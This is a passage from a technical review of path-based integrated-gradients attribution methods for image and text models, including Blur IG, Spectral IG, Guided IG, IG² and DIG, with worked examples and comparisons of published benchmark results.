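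The Maltese result shows that the coarse image wasn't enough for the network. The bridge result supports only the weaker conclusion that the coarse image was enough. The network is already confident by the time the rivets and cables appear, so they can add little to its output, even if it could have recognised the bridge from them alone.

Reading attributions by scale also requires enough steps at the fine end. Suppose the path has 200 steps and a maximum $\sigma$ of 35. Equal steps in $\alpha$, as in the published sum, put only 0.7% of the path below $\sigma = 3$, so one or two steps cover everything that distinguishes the Maltese. Equal steps in $\sigma$ would put about 17 steps in that range. Singhi and Kumari observed that the image sharpens noticeably only in about the last 10% of the steps, which fits equal steps in $\sigma$ better. They also ran a test that restores the pixels with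 the highest attributions to a degraded image and tracks how soon the network classifies it correctly. Going from 8 to 128 steps raised Blur IG's score on InceptionV3 by 0.124, and IG's by only 0.033.

### Does blurring only remove features?

Attribution methods treat a change in output as the effect of removing something from the image. If a step along the path adds a feature instead, the resulting score is about something that was never in the image. Xu and colleagues therefore borrow an axiom from scale-space theory, the study of increasingly smoothed images. The axiom, called causality, requires that as smoothing increases, a pixel brighter than its neighbours does not get brighter and a pixel darker than its neighbours does not get darker.

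Blurring satisfies this because diffusion moves each pixel's value towards those of its neighbours. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem showing that the Gaussian is the only smoothing kernel that satisfies causality, treats all directions and all scales alike, and changes continuously with scale.

Dimming violates the axiom because it makes dark spots darker. At half brightness, a spot of brightness 0.2 in surroundings of 0.8 falls to 0.1. This seems harmless, since the surroundings fall to 0.4 and the contrast halves too, and Xu and colleagues accept that dimming creates no new spots. A path to random noise does create new spots. Halfway along it, a clear sky is full of speckles, and the network may respond to them. On a photograph of a starfish, IG with a noise baseline marked spurious features outside the animal.

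Even blurring can create new local maxima, because the axiom only rules out strengthening maxima that already exist. For example, a dim patch may be joined to a bright one by a narrow ridge that gets brighter all the way along. The dim patch isn't a local maximum at first, because the ridge leads upwards from it. But blurring flattens the narrow ridge faster than the patches, and the dim patch then becomes a local maximum.

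The axiom also doesn't constrain what the network recognises. As a recording of a violin became more blurred, the network's prediction changed from violin to synthesizer and then to singing bowl. The network also often classified blurred lemons as ping-pong balls. Blurring added nothing to the image, but it removed the texture that counted against a ping-pong ball.

Xu and colleagues consider such mistakes natural and tested this on 50 photographs from each of 100 classes. For each photograph, they recorded the last wrong label the network predicted along the path before it reached the right one. They then measured the distance between the two labels in WordNet, a tree of concepts, by adding the steps from each label to their nearest shared ancestor. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a noise baseline. Two labels with the same parent are 2 steps apart, so the typical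 last mistake was far from the right answer with either method.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the difference was larger than 0.25, which is harder to show than a difference above zero. The result was just significant, with $t = 1.674$ against a threshold of 1.660. The published numbers imply that a test against zero would have given a $t$ of about 2.9. But 0.25 is nearly the largest value that would have passed, so the data support a real but possibly small advantage over the noise baseline, which creates speckles. Xu and colleagues also ran the test with a black baseline but give no average for it.

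### Locating objects and lesions

Xu and colleagues compared attribution maps with human annotations using the localisation AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a random pixel inside the annotated region has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They also reported F1, which combines the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the region with the share of the region that the map highlights.

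The annotations were bounding boxes on 9,684 ImageNet photographs and outlines of lesions on 141 retina images. The comparison included two methods that produce coarser maps. GradCAM uses the gradients of a late layer of the network, and XRAI sums IG scores over image segments, which it finds without using the network.

| Method | ImageNet, AUC | ImageNet, F1 | Retina, AUC | Retina, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
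| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.805 | 0.285 |
| GradCAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.817 | 0.249 |
| IG, random noise | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| IG, black | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| IG, black and white averaged | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.693 | 0.831 | 0.293 |

Blur IG has the best AUC of the IG variants on both datasets. On ImageNet, averaging a black and a white baseline achieves about two-thirds of Blur IG's gain over black alone. On the retina images, Blur IG's lead is 0.003, too small to mean much with 141 images, and all three versions of IG have a higher F1 than Blur IG. A map that matches an annotation may still not be faithful to the network.

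Individual images are better evidence for the method. A network correctly classified a container as "eggnog", and only Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while IG and GradCAM highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues then tested the network on similar containers without the label, and it classified them as water jugs. They could therefore conclude from the network's behaviour, rather than from the look of the map, that the label mattered.

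The audio example is less specific to blurring. A network that tags sound clips gave a violin recording the tags "violin" and "music". For "violin", the total attribution was positive in the upper half of the frequencies and negative in the lower half, and the positive total was about 19 times larger in size. For "music", the signs were reversed, so the two tags relied on different parts of the sound. But the network's input is a spectrogram, a picture with frequency on the vertical axis, and the attributions are scores for positions in that picture. IG might have shown the same contrast, but Xu and colleagues don't report whether it did.

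Singhi and Kumari obtained mixed results on ten ImageNet networks. Blur IG scored lower than IG on the insertion test for six of them, but higher on the accuracy test described earlier for nine. Blur IG's insertion score also jumped from 0.039 on VGG16 to 0.256 on the closely related VGG19, while IG's rose from 0.049 to 0.058. Such a large jump makes it hard to draw any conclusion about Blur IG from these scores.

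### The blurred image is still a baseline

Blur IG removes the need to choose a baseline colour, but it still has a baseline, although Xu and colleagues present it as removing the need for one. The path starts at the most blurred image, and the scores explain the difference between the model's output there and its output at the input. A very wide blur makes the starting image close to a uniform field in the photograph's average colour, while a narrower one keeps the broad areas of light and dark. The maximum blur therefore sets the baseline, and Xu and colleagues advise making it large enough that no information remains.

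The path's starting point also depends on which values the blur uses for pixels beyond the edge of the image. With a very wide blur, the path starts from the image's average colour if those pixels mirror the image, and from black if they are black.

Like expected gradients, blurring moves the blind spot from black to an average colour. In a linear model, a pixel that already has the photograph's average colour gets a score of zero.

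The problem is clearest with a uniform image. Suppose a network sorts paint samples by colour and is 99% sure that a plain red square is red. Blurring the square with mirrored borders leaves every pixel unchanged, so every score is zero, even though the network based its answer entirely on colour. Completeness still holds, because the output is 0.99 at both ends of the path and the scores only have to sum to the difference.

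The product $F = x_1x_2$ behaves in the same way if we treat the features as two neighbouring pixels. At the input (1, 1), Blur IG gives (0, 0), while IG from black gives each pixel 1/2. At (1, 0), the path starts from (0.5, 0.5), the output falls from 0.25 to 0, and the scores are 0.125 and −0.375.

With two pixels, the blur path is a straight line, so Blur IG is the same as IG from the average colour. In photographs the blur path is curved, but the curve may matter less than the starting point. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* scores each method by its insertion score minus its deletion score. On ImageNet with ResNet18, Blur IG scored 0.312 and plain IG from a blurred baseline scored 0.304, both about double IG's score from black. These figures come from two separate experiments, but they suggest that nearly all of Blur IG's gain over IG from black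 comes from the baseline. Google Cloud's attribution tool offers plain IG from a blurred baseline if the user sets the width of the blur, and otherwise starts from black.

Blurring also favours some features over others. On a photograph of a baboon, Xu and colleagues found that IG with a greyscale copy as the baseline marked the pink face, IG with a black baseline marked the light areas, and Blur IG followed the outline of the head and limbs. They describe Blur IG's result as a bias towards shape. Plain IG with a blurred baseline similarly favours edges.

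### Building the image from its largest components

Spectral IG, from May 2026, keeps the order from coarse to fine but lets the user choose the baseline, normally black. It treats each colour channel of the difference between input and baseline as a matrix and applies a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$x - x' = \sum_k s_k\,a_k b_k^{\top},\qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

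In each pattern $a_kb_k^{\top}$, every row is a multiple of the same row. The first few patterns give the closest approximation to the difference, in squared error, that this number of patterns can give. In natural photographs the large ones mostly carry the broad layout and the small ones carry texture and noise. The path adds them in order of size:

1. Compute the decomposition once, for each colour channel.
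2. Let pattern $k$ start to enter at position $(1-\omega)(1 - s_k/s_1)$ on the path and grow steadily until it is complete, a distance $\omega$ later.
3. At each of 200 points, multiply the gradient by the change in each pixel up to the next point, and add up the results.

The overlap $\omega$ is 0.4 by default. At $\omega = 1$ all the patterns grow together, and the method becomes plain IG. The path doesn't depend on the model, so completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom all hold.

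A uniform image has only one pattern relative to black, so Spectral IG gives it the same scores as IG. The two equal pixels get 1/2 each instead of Blur IG's zeros. However, the path isn't always monotone. In a square of four pixels with 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, the bottom right pixel brightens to 0.41 on the way from black before it returns to 0, and the top left pixel overshoots to 1.16, which is brighter than white. If the output is the product of the top left and bottom right pixels, it is 0 for both the black image and the input. IG gives both pixels a score of zero, but Spectral IG gives the top left 0.22 and the bottom right −0.22. Spectral IG can thus give a black pixel a nonzero score with a black baseline, but both scores here arise only because the path brightens the bottom right pixel, which is black in both images.

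The main experiments use three datasets and three networks. The table gives insertion minus deletion, so higher is better.

| Dataset and network | IG | Blur IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.312 | 0.342 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.326 | 0.374 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.347 | 0.378 |
| Pet breeds, ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.546 | 0.521 |
| Flowers, ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.253 |

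Spectral IG beat IG in all nine combinations and Blur IG in all but the last two rows. It was also slightly better at locating objects. Its highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 67% of the ImageNet photographs, compared with 65% for Blur IG. Each explanation took 1.21 seconds, about 16% longer than with IG.

The coarse-to-fine order alone can't explain these results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* also tests paths that build the image from other components in the same order. A path based on the discrete cosine transform, which splits every image into the same fixed set of waves, averaged 0.273 over the nine combinations, below plain IG's 0.288. The path based on the singular value decomposition averaged 0.405. The paper concludes that it helps to adapt the components to each image.

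When both methods start from a blurred copy instead of black, most of Spectral IG's advantage disappears, with a score of 0.314 against 0.304 for IG. Spectral IG is also sensitive to the overlap $\omega$. On the pet photographs with ResNet18, raising $\omega$ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the score from 0.518 to 0.363, which is below plain IG. The paper attributes the drop to the path becoming too much like a straight line, but this doesn't explain why the drop is so sudden or why the score falls below that of plain IG, which follows a straight line.

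The method does not carry over well to text. With the default overlap, it scored below IG in three of four tests on film-review classifiers whose inputs were matrices of word embeddings. The largest components of such a matrix don't necessarily capture the gist of a sentence the way those of a photograph capture its layout.

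## What does a path chosen by the model's own gradients change?

The blur and spectral paths are the same for every network. Guided IG, an adaptive path method, uses the network's gradients to choose which pixels to change at each step. The general formula for path methods still applies, but the path $\gamma$ now also depends on the model.

### Steep to the sides, level ahead

Kapishnikov and colleagues measured the model's gradient along the straight line from a black image to a photograph. The size of the whole gradient, which includes slopes in every direction, was about ten times larger than the slope along the line, which determines what the attributions add up to. In their example, the output was nearly flat over the last 70% of the path, while the gradient stayed large. They explain that images with much higher and much lower scores lie very close to any point on the line, so the output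 changes steeply in other directions even where it is flat along the line.

On such a stretch, the contributions of different pixels cancel each other, but a single pixel's contributions can still add up along the path and make the map noisy. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the gradients at different points are correlated, so an irrelevant pixel's contributions keep the same sign instead of cancelling. Over 200 points, contributions of equal size with random signs typically add up to about 14 times a single one ($\sqrt{200}$), whereas contributions of the same sign add up to 200 times.

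The ideal path would therefore minimize the total size of all contributions, regardless of sign:

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\right| d\alpha .$$

This quantity can't fall below $|F(x) - F(x')|$, and it reaches that value only if no contribution ever opposes the overall change. So when the output rises, the objective treats every negative contribution as noise, even if the feature is real evidence against the prediction.

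### The greedy algorithm

Finding the best path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Guided IG approximates it greedily with $T$ steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image, starting from the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute partial derivatives.
3. Move these pixels towards their final values until the total remaining distance, summed over all pixels, has shrunk by $1/T$ of its original value. If they arrive before that, select the next 10% using the same gradient and continue.
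4. Multiply each pixel's movement by its partial derivative and add the result to its attribution.
5. Repeat from the new image until every pixel has its final value.

Pixels with large gradients wait, in the hope that their gradients will have fallen by the time they move.

The path is monotone, since no pixel moves away from its final value. The sum of the distances that the pixels travel is therefore the same as on the straight line. The path's Euclidean length is greater, by a factor of up to $\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ features, or about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

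In principle, Guided IG takes about as much computation as IG, but it runs more slowly because each step depends on the gradient from the step before. IG's points are known in advance, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at once. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, measured 37 seconds per photograph for Guided IG and 8 for IG.

A path that strays far from the straight line may also pass through images unlike any in the training data. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this by making the path pass through anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the line. $K$ anchors divide the line into $K+1$ segments, and the method runs Guided IG on each segment and adds the results. As $K$ grows, the scores approach those of IG. An anchor can also make the scores worse if it falls in a region where the gradient is large.

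### Small changes can reverse the scores

The calculations in this part don't come from the literature. They apply the published definition of Guided IG to small functions.

For the product $F = x_1x_2$, each feature's partial derivative is the other feature's value, so the two derivatives are equal on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Guided IG moves features with equal derivatives together, so the path stays on the diagonal and each feature gets an attribution of 1/2, as with IG.

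If the path now starts from $(0, \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the derivative is 0 for $x_2$ and $\varepsilon$ for $x_1$, so $x_2$ moves first. While it moves, $x_1$ stays at 0, so the attribution to $x_2$ is 0. Then $x_1$ moves with $x_2$ already at 1 and gets all the attribution. Starting from $(\varepsilon, 0)$ reverses the result. IG's scores change by only $\varepsilon/2$. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

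| Baseline | Input | IG | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (0, 0.01) | (1, 1) | 0.505, 0.495 | 1, 0 |
| (0.01, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.495, 0.505 | 0, 1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1.01) | 0.505, 0.505 | 1.01, 0 |

A change in the input has the same effect, as the last row shows. Once $x_2$ gets slightly ahead of $x_1$, its derivative becomes the smaller of the two, so $x_2$ keeps moving until it reaches its final value.

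Anchors reduce the problem by returning the path to the line. For the baseline $(0, \varepsilon)$ with $\varepsilon$ close to 0, the score of $x_1$ with $K$ anchors is

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2(K+1)},$$

which is 1 without anchors, 0.75 with one and 0.524 with 20. In a photograph, thousands of pixels move at each step, so a single tie matters less, but the order in which pixels move can still change abruptly.

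The rule can also favour the weaker of two features. For $F = \min(1,\ 2x_1 + 0.8x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Guided IG moves $x_2$ first because its slope is smaller, giving 0.8 to $x_2$ and leaving 0.2 for $x_1$. IG gives 0.71 to $x_1$ and 0.29 to $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ back to 0 leaves the output at 1, while setting $x_1$ back lowers it to 0.8, so IG ranks the features correctly here and Guided IG doesn't. Something similar could happen in an image classifier that can recognise a bird from either its head or its wing.

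Guided IG also does not reliably separate real effects from artefacts on flat stretches. For the earlier function in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ have strong and opposite effects, it gives scores of 3 and −2, compared with IG's 3.5 and −2.5, so it keeps the real opposition. In the version where the opposition exists only while both features are partly present, the two derivatives have the same size all along the diagonal, so the path stays straight and Guided IG returns the same misleading scores as IG.

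### Which axioms survive

Completeness still holds, because it holds for any path between two fixed endpoints. A feature that doesn't affect the model's output has a derivative of zero everywhere, so it still gets zero attribution. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, so they get the same path and the same scores.

Guided IG can violate linearity because adding two models changes the path. For $x_1x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), it gives (0.5, 0.5), and for $0.1x_2$ it gives (0, 0.1). Linearity requires (0.5, 0.6) for the sum of the two functions, but Guided IG gives (0, 1.1). The extra term makes the derivative for $x_2$ larger at the start, so $x_1$ moves first and receives no attribution. Adding any positive multiple of $x_2$, however small, would reduce the attribution for $x_1$ to zero.

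Sarpong and Commey write that Guided IG loses symmetry because its path depends on the gradients, but Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it preserves symmetry. If two features are interchangeable and have equal values, their partial derivatives are equal, so the algorithm either moves both or leaves both. They stay equal at every step and receive equal credit. The proof is sound as long as the software treats features with tied partial derivatives alike, as the published pseudocode does. But the axiom covers only features that are equal in both the input and the baseline, so it doesn't apply to the last three rows of the table.

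### Better at finding objects, with exceptions

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the maps with the same localisation AUC that Xu and colleagues used for Blur IG. They used roughly 3,800 to 4,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three networks, 5,000 photographs from Open Images, and 165 retina images. Methods that needed a baseline started from a black image and took 200 steps.

| Images and network | Edge detector | IG | Blur IG | Guided IG, no anchors | Guided IG, 20 anchors | GradCAM |
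|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.611 | 0.629 | 0.652 | 0.705 | 0.691 | 0.776 |
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.610 | 0.655 | 0.662 | 0.712 | 0.696 | 0.761 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.611 | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.755 |
| Open Images | 0.606 | 0.557 | 0.619 | 0.630 | 0.624 | 0.474 |
| Retina | 0.643 | 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.619 | 0.863 | 0.837 |

On ordinary photographs, Guided IG clearly beats IG, and it works slightly better without anchors than with them. On the retina images, Guided IG without anchors does worse than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. With 20 anchors, it has the best score on those images. Kapishnikov and colleagues recommend 20 as a default but don't explain why the retina network needs them.

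Averaging IG over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, also raises its score on Inception, from 0.655 to 0.773, compared with 0.712 for Guided IG. Averaging Guided IG with 20 anchors in the same way raises its score to 0.795. Kapishnikov and colleagues suspect that both techniques remove the same noise. But averaging requires a complete run for every noisy copy.

Kapishnikov and colleagues also used the softmax information curve, which needs no human annotations. This test reveals the highest-scoring regions of the image first and tracks how quickly the network's probability for the class rises. A larger area under the curve is better. Every method in the table except Blur IG averages a run from a black baseline and a run from a white baseline.

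| Method | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.402 | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.694 |
| Blur IG | 0.411 | 0.501 | 0.560 | 0.659 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.423 | 0.516 | 0.550 | 0.634 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.453 | 0.546 | 0.584 | 0.701 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.453 | 0.551 | 0.592 | 0.734 |

Here anchors help on every network, although they lowered the localisation score on ImageNet. Without them, Guided IG does worse than IG on Open Images. The least constrained path therefore produces the maps that fit the objects best, but a path closer to the straight line better identifies the pixels that the network's output depends on.

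A later comparison by Myana and colleagues is much less favourable to Guided IG. They tested six newer ImageNet networks, again with a black baseline and 200 steps. On the deletion test, Guided IG did worse than IG on all six networks and came last of six methods on five of them. It also did worse than IG on all six when they restored pixels to a blurred image and tracked the network's accuracy. On the insertion test it beat IG on two networks, by a wide margin on one (0.356 against 0.169 on MobileNetV4). They object that avoiding large gradients discards useful signal along with the noise. This could hurt Guided IG on a deletion test, as it would for the function $\min(1,\ 2x_1 + 0.8x_2)$, where the method ranks $x_2$ first even though removing $x_2$ changes nothing. No one has tested whether this happens in the six networks.

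### A test with a known answer

The correct attributions for a photograph are unknown, so Kapishnikov and colleagues constructed a case where the attributions should be zero. Each path starts at an image $A$, goes through random points $B$ and $C$, and returns to $A$. They define the correct attribution as the average over all possible paths. Reversing a closed path flips the sign of its scores, so the average for each pixel is zero. They ran each method on the three segments, added up the scores and measured the mean squared error, using 50 closed paths for each of 200 images.

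| Method | MobileNet | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Guided IG | $0.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Guided IG's error is about four to five times smaller, but halving every score would divide the error by four. Guided IG is designed to keep contributions small, so its error may be lower only because its scores are smaller. Dividing the error by the average squared score on the segments would control for this, but the paper reports only the raw errors.

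A low error also doesn't show that the scores are informative. Suppose a method divides each change in output equally among all the pixels. The changes around a closed path add up to zero, so the method's error is zero, even though its maps contain no information about which pixels matter.

The shape of the closed path matters too. On a path from $A$ to $B$ and straight back, IG would have no error because it would retrace the same line. Guided IG may return by another route. For the product $x_1x_2$, its attributions are (1, 0) on the way from (0, 0.01) to (1, 1) but about (−0.5, −0.5) on the way back, which leaves an error of about 0.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$.

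### Following the gradient instead of avoiding it

A path can also keep contributions from cancelling by moving along the gradient. Each feature then moves in proportion to its partial derivative, so its contribution is proportional to the square of that derivative and is never negative. The noise objective therefore takes its lowest possible value, $|F(x) - F(x')|$. Guided IG serves the same purpose with the opposite rule, since it keeps the contributions small, while on a path along the gradient they all add to the change in output.

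Such a path starts at the input and follows the gradient, and the point it reaches becomes the baseline. The drawback is that nobody can choose that point. In a linear model, the scores are then proportional to the squared weights for every input, as they were with the nearest point on the decision boundary.

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, take this approach. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network predict the wrong class. Their method uses such examples as baselines. Let $f^t$ be the probability of the predicted class and $f^i$ that of a wrong one:

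1. Pick a wrong class $i$ at random.
2. Compute the gradients of $f^i$ and $f^t$ at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount, 0.05 in the experiments, in the direction that raises $f^i$.
4. Multiply each pixel's movement by its partial derivative of $f^t$, reverse the sign, and add the result to its attribution.
5. Stop when the network predicts class $i$, or after a maximum of about 20 steps.
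6. Repeat this for 20 wrong classes and add up the maps.

The rationale for summing over classes is that the class probabilities add up to 1. At any single image, the gradient of the predicted class's probability is therefore the negative sum of the gradients for all the other classes, so explaining why the network chose "koala" is the same as explaining why it rejected everything else. But this identity requires all the gradients to be taken at the same image, and the paths to different wrong classes soon separate.

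Following the gradient in pixel space doesn't always give a straight line in the space of features that the network's last hidden layer computes. Pan and colleagues argue that it does, which would make it the shortest path in that space. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of those features with respect to the pixels, and $w$ the desired direction in feature space. The gradient in pixel space is $J^{\top}w$, and moving the image that way shifts the features by $JJ^{\top}w$, which needn't point along $w$. Moving every pixel by the same amount changes the direction further.

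The map for a single wrong class can still be informative. When Pan and colleagues explained why a photograph showed a koala and not toilet tissue, the map highlighted only the animal. When the wrong class was polecat, the map also highlighted part of the tree trunk, perhaps because koalas live in trees and polecats don't.

With only two classes, this method can't give a negative score. Raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so every move the method makes lowers $f^t$ or leaves it unchanged, and every pixel gets credit for that.

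On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the method did well at insertion and poorly at deletion, where lower is better.

| Network and test | IG | Plain gradient | Adversarial, 1 class | Adversarial, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, insertion | 0.294 | 0.537 | 0.408 | 0.561 |
| InceptionV3, deletion | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| ResNet152, insertion | 0.262 | 0.407 | 0.405 | 0.503 |
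| ResNet152, deletion | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.060 |

Pan and colleagues set the deletion results aside because very small deletion scores partly reflect how easily any alteration fools a network. That concern is fair, but it applies to every method in the table. On InceptionV3, their method's insertion score is also only 0.024 higher than the plain gradient's, which requires no path.

They say the method doesn't require choosing a baseline. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) similarly argues that adversarial examples remove ambiguity about the baseline, because the model defines them. But a photograph has many adversarial examples, and the step size, the stopping rule and the sample of wrong classes determine which ones the method uses. An adversarial image of a koala also still looks like a koala, so a person wouldn't recognise the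 baseline as representing the animal's absence.

### Walking towards another image

IG² also builds its path by descending from the input, but it aims for a real example of another class, called the reference. Zhuo and Ge compare images by their representations, the values that the network computes in its second-to-last layer:

1. Choose a reference image $x^r$ from another class.
2. Starting at the input, compute the gradient of the distance between the current image's representation and that of the reference.
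3. Move the image a fixed distance against this gradient, so that its representation becomes more like the reference's.
4. Repeat for hundreds of steps. The final image is the baseline, and the images along the way form the path.
5. Integrate the gradient of the original class score along this path.

If $\gamma_j$ are the images on the path, $\tilde f$ is the representation, $\eta$ is the step size and $W_j$ is the length of the distance gradient at step $j$, the attribution is

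$$\mathrm{IG}^2_i(x) = \sum_j \frac{\partial F(\gamma_j)}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\lVert \tilde f(\gamma_j) - \tilde f(x^r)\rVert}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\eta}{W_j} .$$

The name comes from the product of two gradients. A pixel scores highly only if it matters for both the original class and the difference from the reference. Zhuo and Ge average the result over about ten references.

They illustrate the effect of the path with $F = \max(x_1,\ x_2 - 1)$ at the input (3, 3). IG with the baseline (0, 0) gives $x_2$ no attribution, because $x_1$ is the larger term along the whole straight line. IG² gives $x_2$ a share because its path first lowers $x_1$ until the two terms are equal, and then has to lower both features. This path ends at the baseline (0, 1), but changing the baseline alone would still leave $x_2$ with no attribution, since $x_1$ is also the larger term on the straight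 line from (0, 1).

The experiments cover ImageNet, questions sorted by answer type, maps of defects on silicon wafers, and face attributes such as "black hair". Higher values are better throughout this table.

| Dataset and test | IG | Guided IG | Expected gradients | IG² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, localisation AUC | 0.536 | 0.599 | 0.666 | 0.805 |
| Wafers, localisation AUC | 0.732 | 0.758 | 0.850 | 0.849 |
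| Faces, localisation AUC | 0.705 | 0.653 | 0.698 | 0.795 |
| ImageNet, information curve | 0.476 | 0.545 | 0.557 | 0.656 |
| Questions, information curve | 0.937 | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.942 |
| Wafers, information curve | 0.829 | 0.789 | 0.883 | 0.898 |
| Faces, information curve | 0.740 | 0.744 | 0.737 | 0.815 |

IG² leads in six of the seven rows, although its margin on the questions is negligible. But IG and Guided IG started from a zero baseline, while IG² used a baseline fitted to both the image and the network. Zhuo and Ge separated the effects of the path and the baseline on the wafer maps.

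| Path | Baseline | Localisation AUC | Information curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Straight line | From IG² | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| Guided IG | From IG² | 0.781 | 0.819 |
| IG² | From IG² | 0.849 | 0.898 |

Nearly all of the gain in localisation comes from the baseline, since the straight line from that baseline already scores 0.845. Most of the gain on the information curve comes from the path. Guided IG does worse than the straight line on both measures when they start from this baseline, which is further evidence that avoiding large gradients doesn't always help.

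Zhuo and Ge describe the IG² baseline as realistic, but the algorithm requires only that its representation resemble the reference's. On ImageNet, they used 500 steps, each with a length of 1,024, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, each step changes a typical value by about 2 levels. If all the steps went in the same direction, they would change that value by almost four times the full range. The actual movement is smaller because the steps change direction, but nothing in the algorithm keeps the values within the valid range.

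The user still has to choose the references. References from classes that the network considers likely gave cleaner maps that covered less of the object. They raised the localisation AUC from 0.864 to 0.905 on photographs with other objects in view, but lowered it from 0.781 to 0.755 on photographs with a plain background. The step size involves a similar trade-off, since small steps leave out parts of the object and large ones add noise. The method took 108 seconds per photograph, about 13 times as long as IG.

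### A path through the network's predictions

*FRInGe* (2026) uses no reference image and instead defines the path by the network's predictions. The target is the prediction that gives every class the same probability. Taking the square root of each class probability turns every possible prediction into a point on a sphere, and the method follows the shortest arc to the target. It picks waypoints along this arc and adjusts the image step by step so that the network's prediction passes close to each one. It then computes attributions by integrating the gradient of the class score along the resulting series of images.

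Many images produce an undecided prediction, so Tan's maximum entropy baseline depended on where the optimization started. *FRInGe* always starts from the image it is explaining, so each image gets its own baseline. The search doesn't always reach an undecided prediction, and then the attributions add up to the change in the model's output between the point where it stopped and the image. Limits on step size keep the path from jumping, and a smoothness term discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. That term probably makes the maps look smoother regardless of what the network does, because each score multiplies a gradient by the change in a pixel's value.

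On six ImageNet networks, the method improved most clearly on a score that also accounts for the size of the attributions. On tests that remove or restore pixels, it was only competitive with earlier methods. The full version must solve a large system of equations at every waypoint. A simplified version that distinguishes only between the predicted class and all the others avoids this step, so it needs less computation, and it produced maps of similar quality.

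## How can a path between word embeddings stay near real words?

The blur path and the paths built from gradients pass through altered images, but text has no equally natural in-between stages. A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each token. In the standard version of BERT, a widely used model that processes a whole sentence at once, each embedding is a list of 768 numbers. IG gives every number its own score, and a word's attribution is the sum of these scores.

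The baseline usually replaces every word with the same token. This can be the padding token, which fills short sentences up to a fixed length, or the mask token, which hides words that BERT learns to guess during training. Models that generate text one token at a time, such as GPT-2, have no mask token. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies IG to a model that takes both text and images, and replaces the user's words with padding tokens, or with end-of-text tokens if the model has no padding token. The end-of-text token has a meaning of its own, so the attributions then depend on how the user's words differ from a sequence of end-of-text tokens.

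BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so its embeddings are isolated points in a very large space. Sanyal and Ren doubted the gradients between these points, so they proposed discretized integrated gradients (DIG).

A point between two words can still be meaningful to a model. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) mixes the embeddings of "cats" and "dogs" and asks language models about the result. The models treat the mixture as an animal, and their answer to whether it meows depends on how much of each word it contains. When a model has to repeat a similar mixture of "apples" and "bananas", the mixture doesn't match any third word. These results weaken the argument that in-between points are meaningless, but they concern mixtures of two related words, whereas IG mixes every word at once with a token that stands for nothing.

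### How DIG builds its path

DIG replaces the evenly spaced points on the line with points $x^1, \dots, x^m$ that lie closer to real embeddings. The attribution of coordinate $i$ is

$$\mathrm{DIG}_i(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big),$$

which is the usual sum for IG if the points are evenly spaced on the straight line. Sanyal and Ren also require the path to be monotone in every coordinate.

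They build the path backwards, from the word to the baseline:

1. List the nearest neighbours of every word in the vocabulary, 500 in the main setting.
2. Among the neighbours of the current word, choose one as the anchor.
3. Keep each of the anchor's coordinates that lies between the current point and the baseline. Replace every other coordinate with the current point's value, moved $1/m$ of the way towards the baseline. Sanyal and Ren call this step MONOTONIZE, and its result is the next point on the path.
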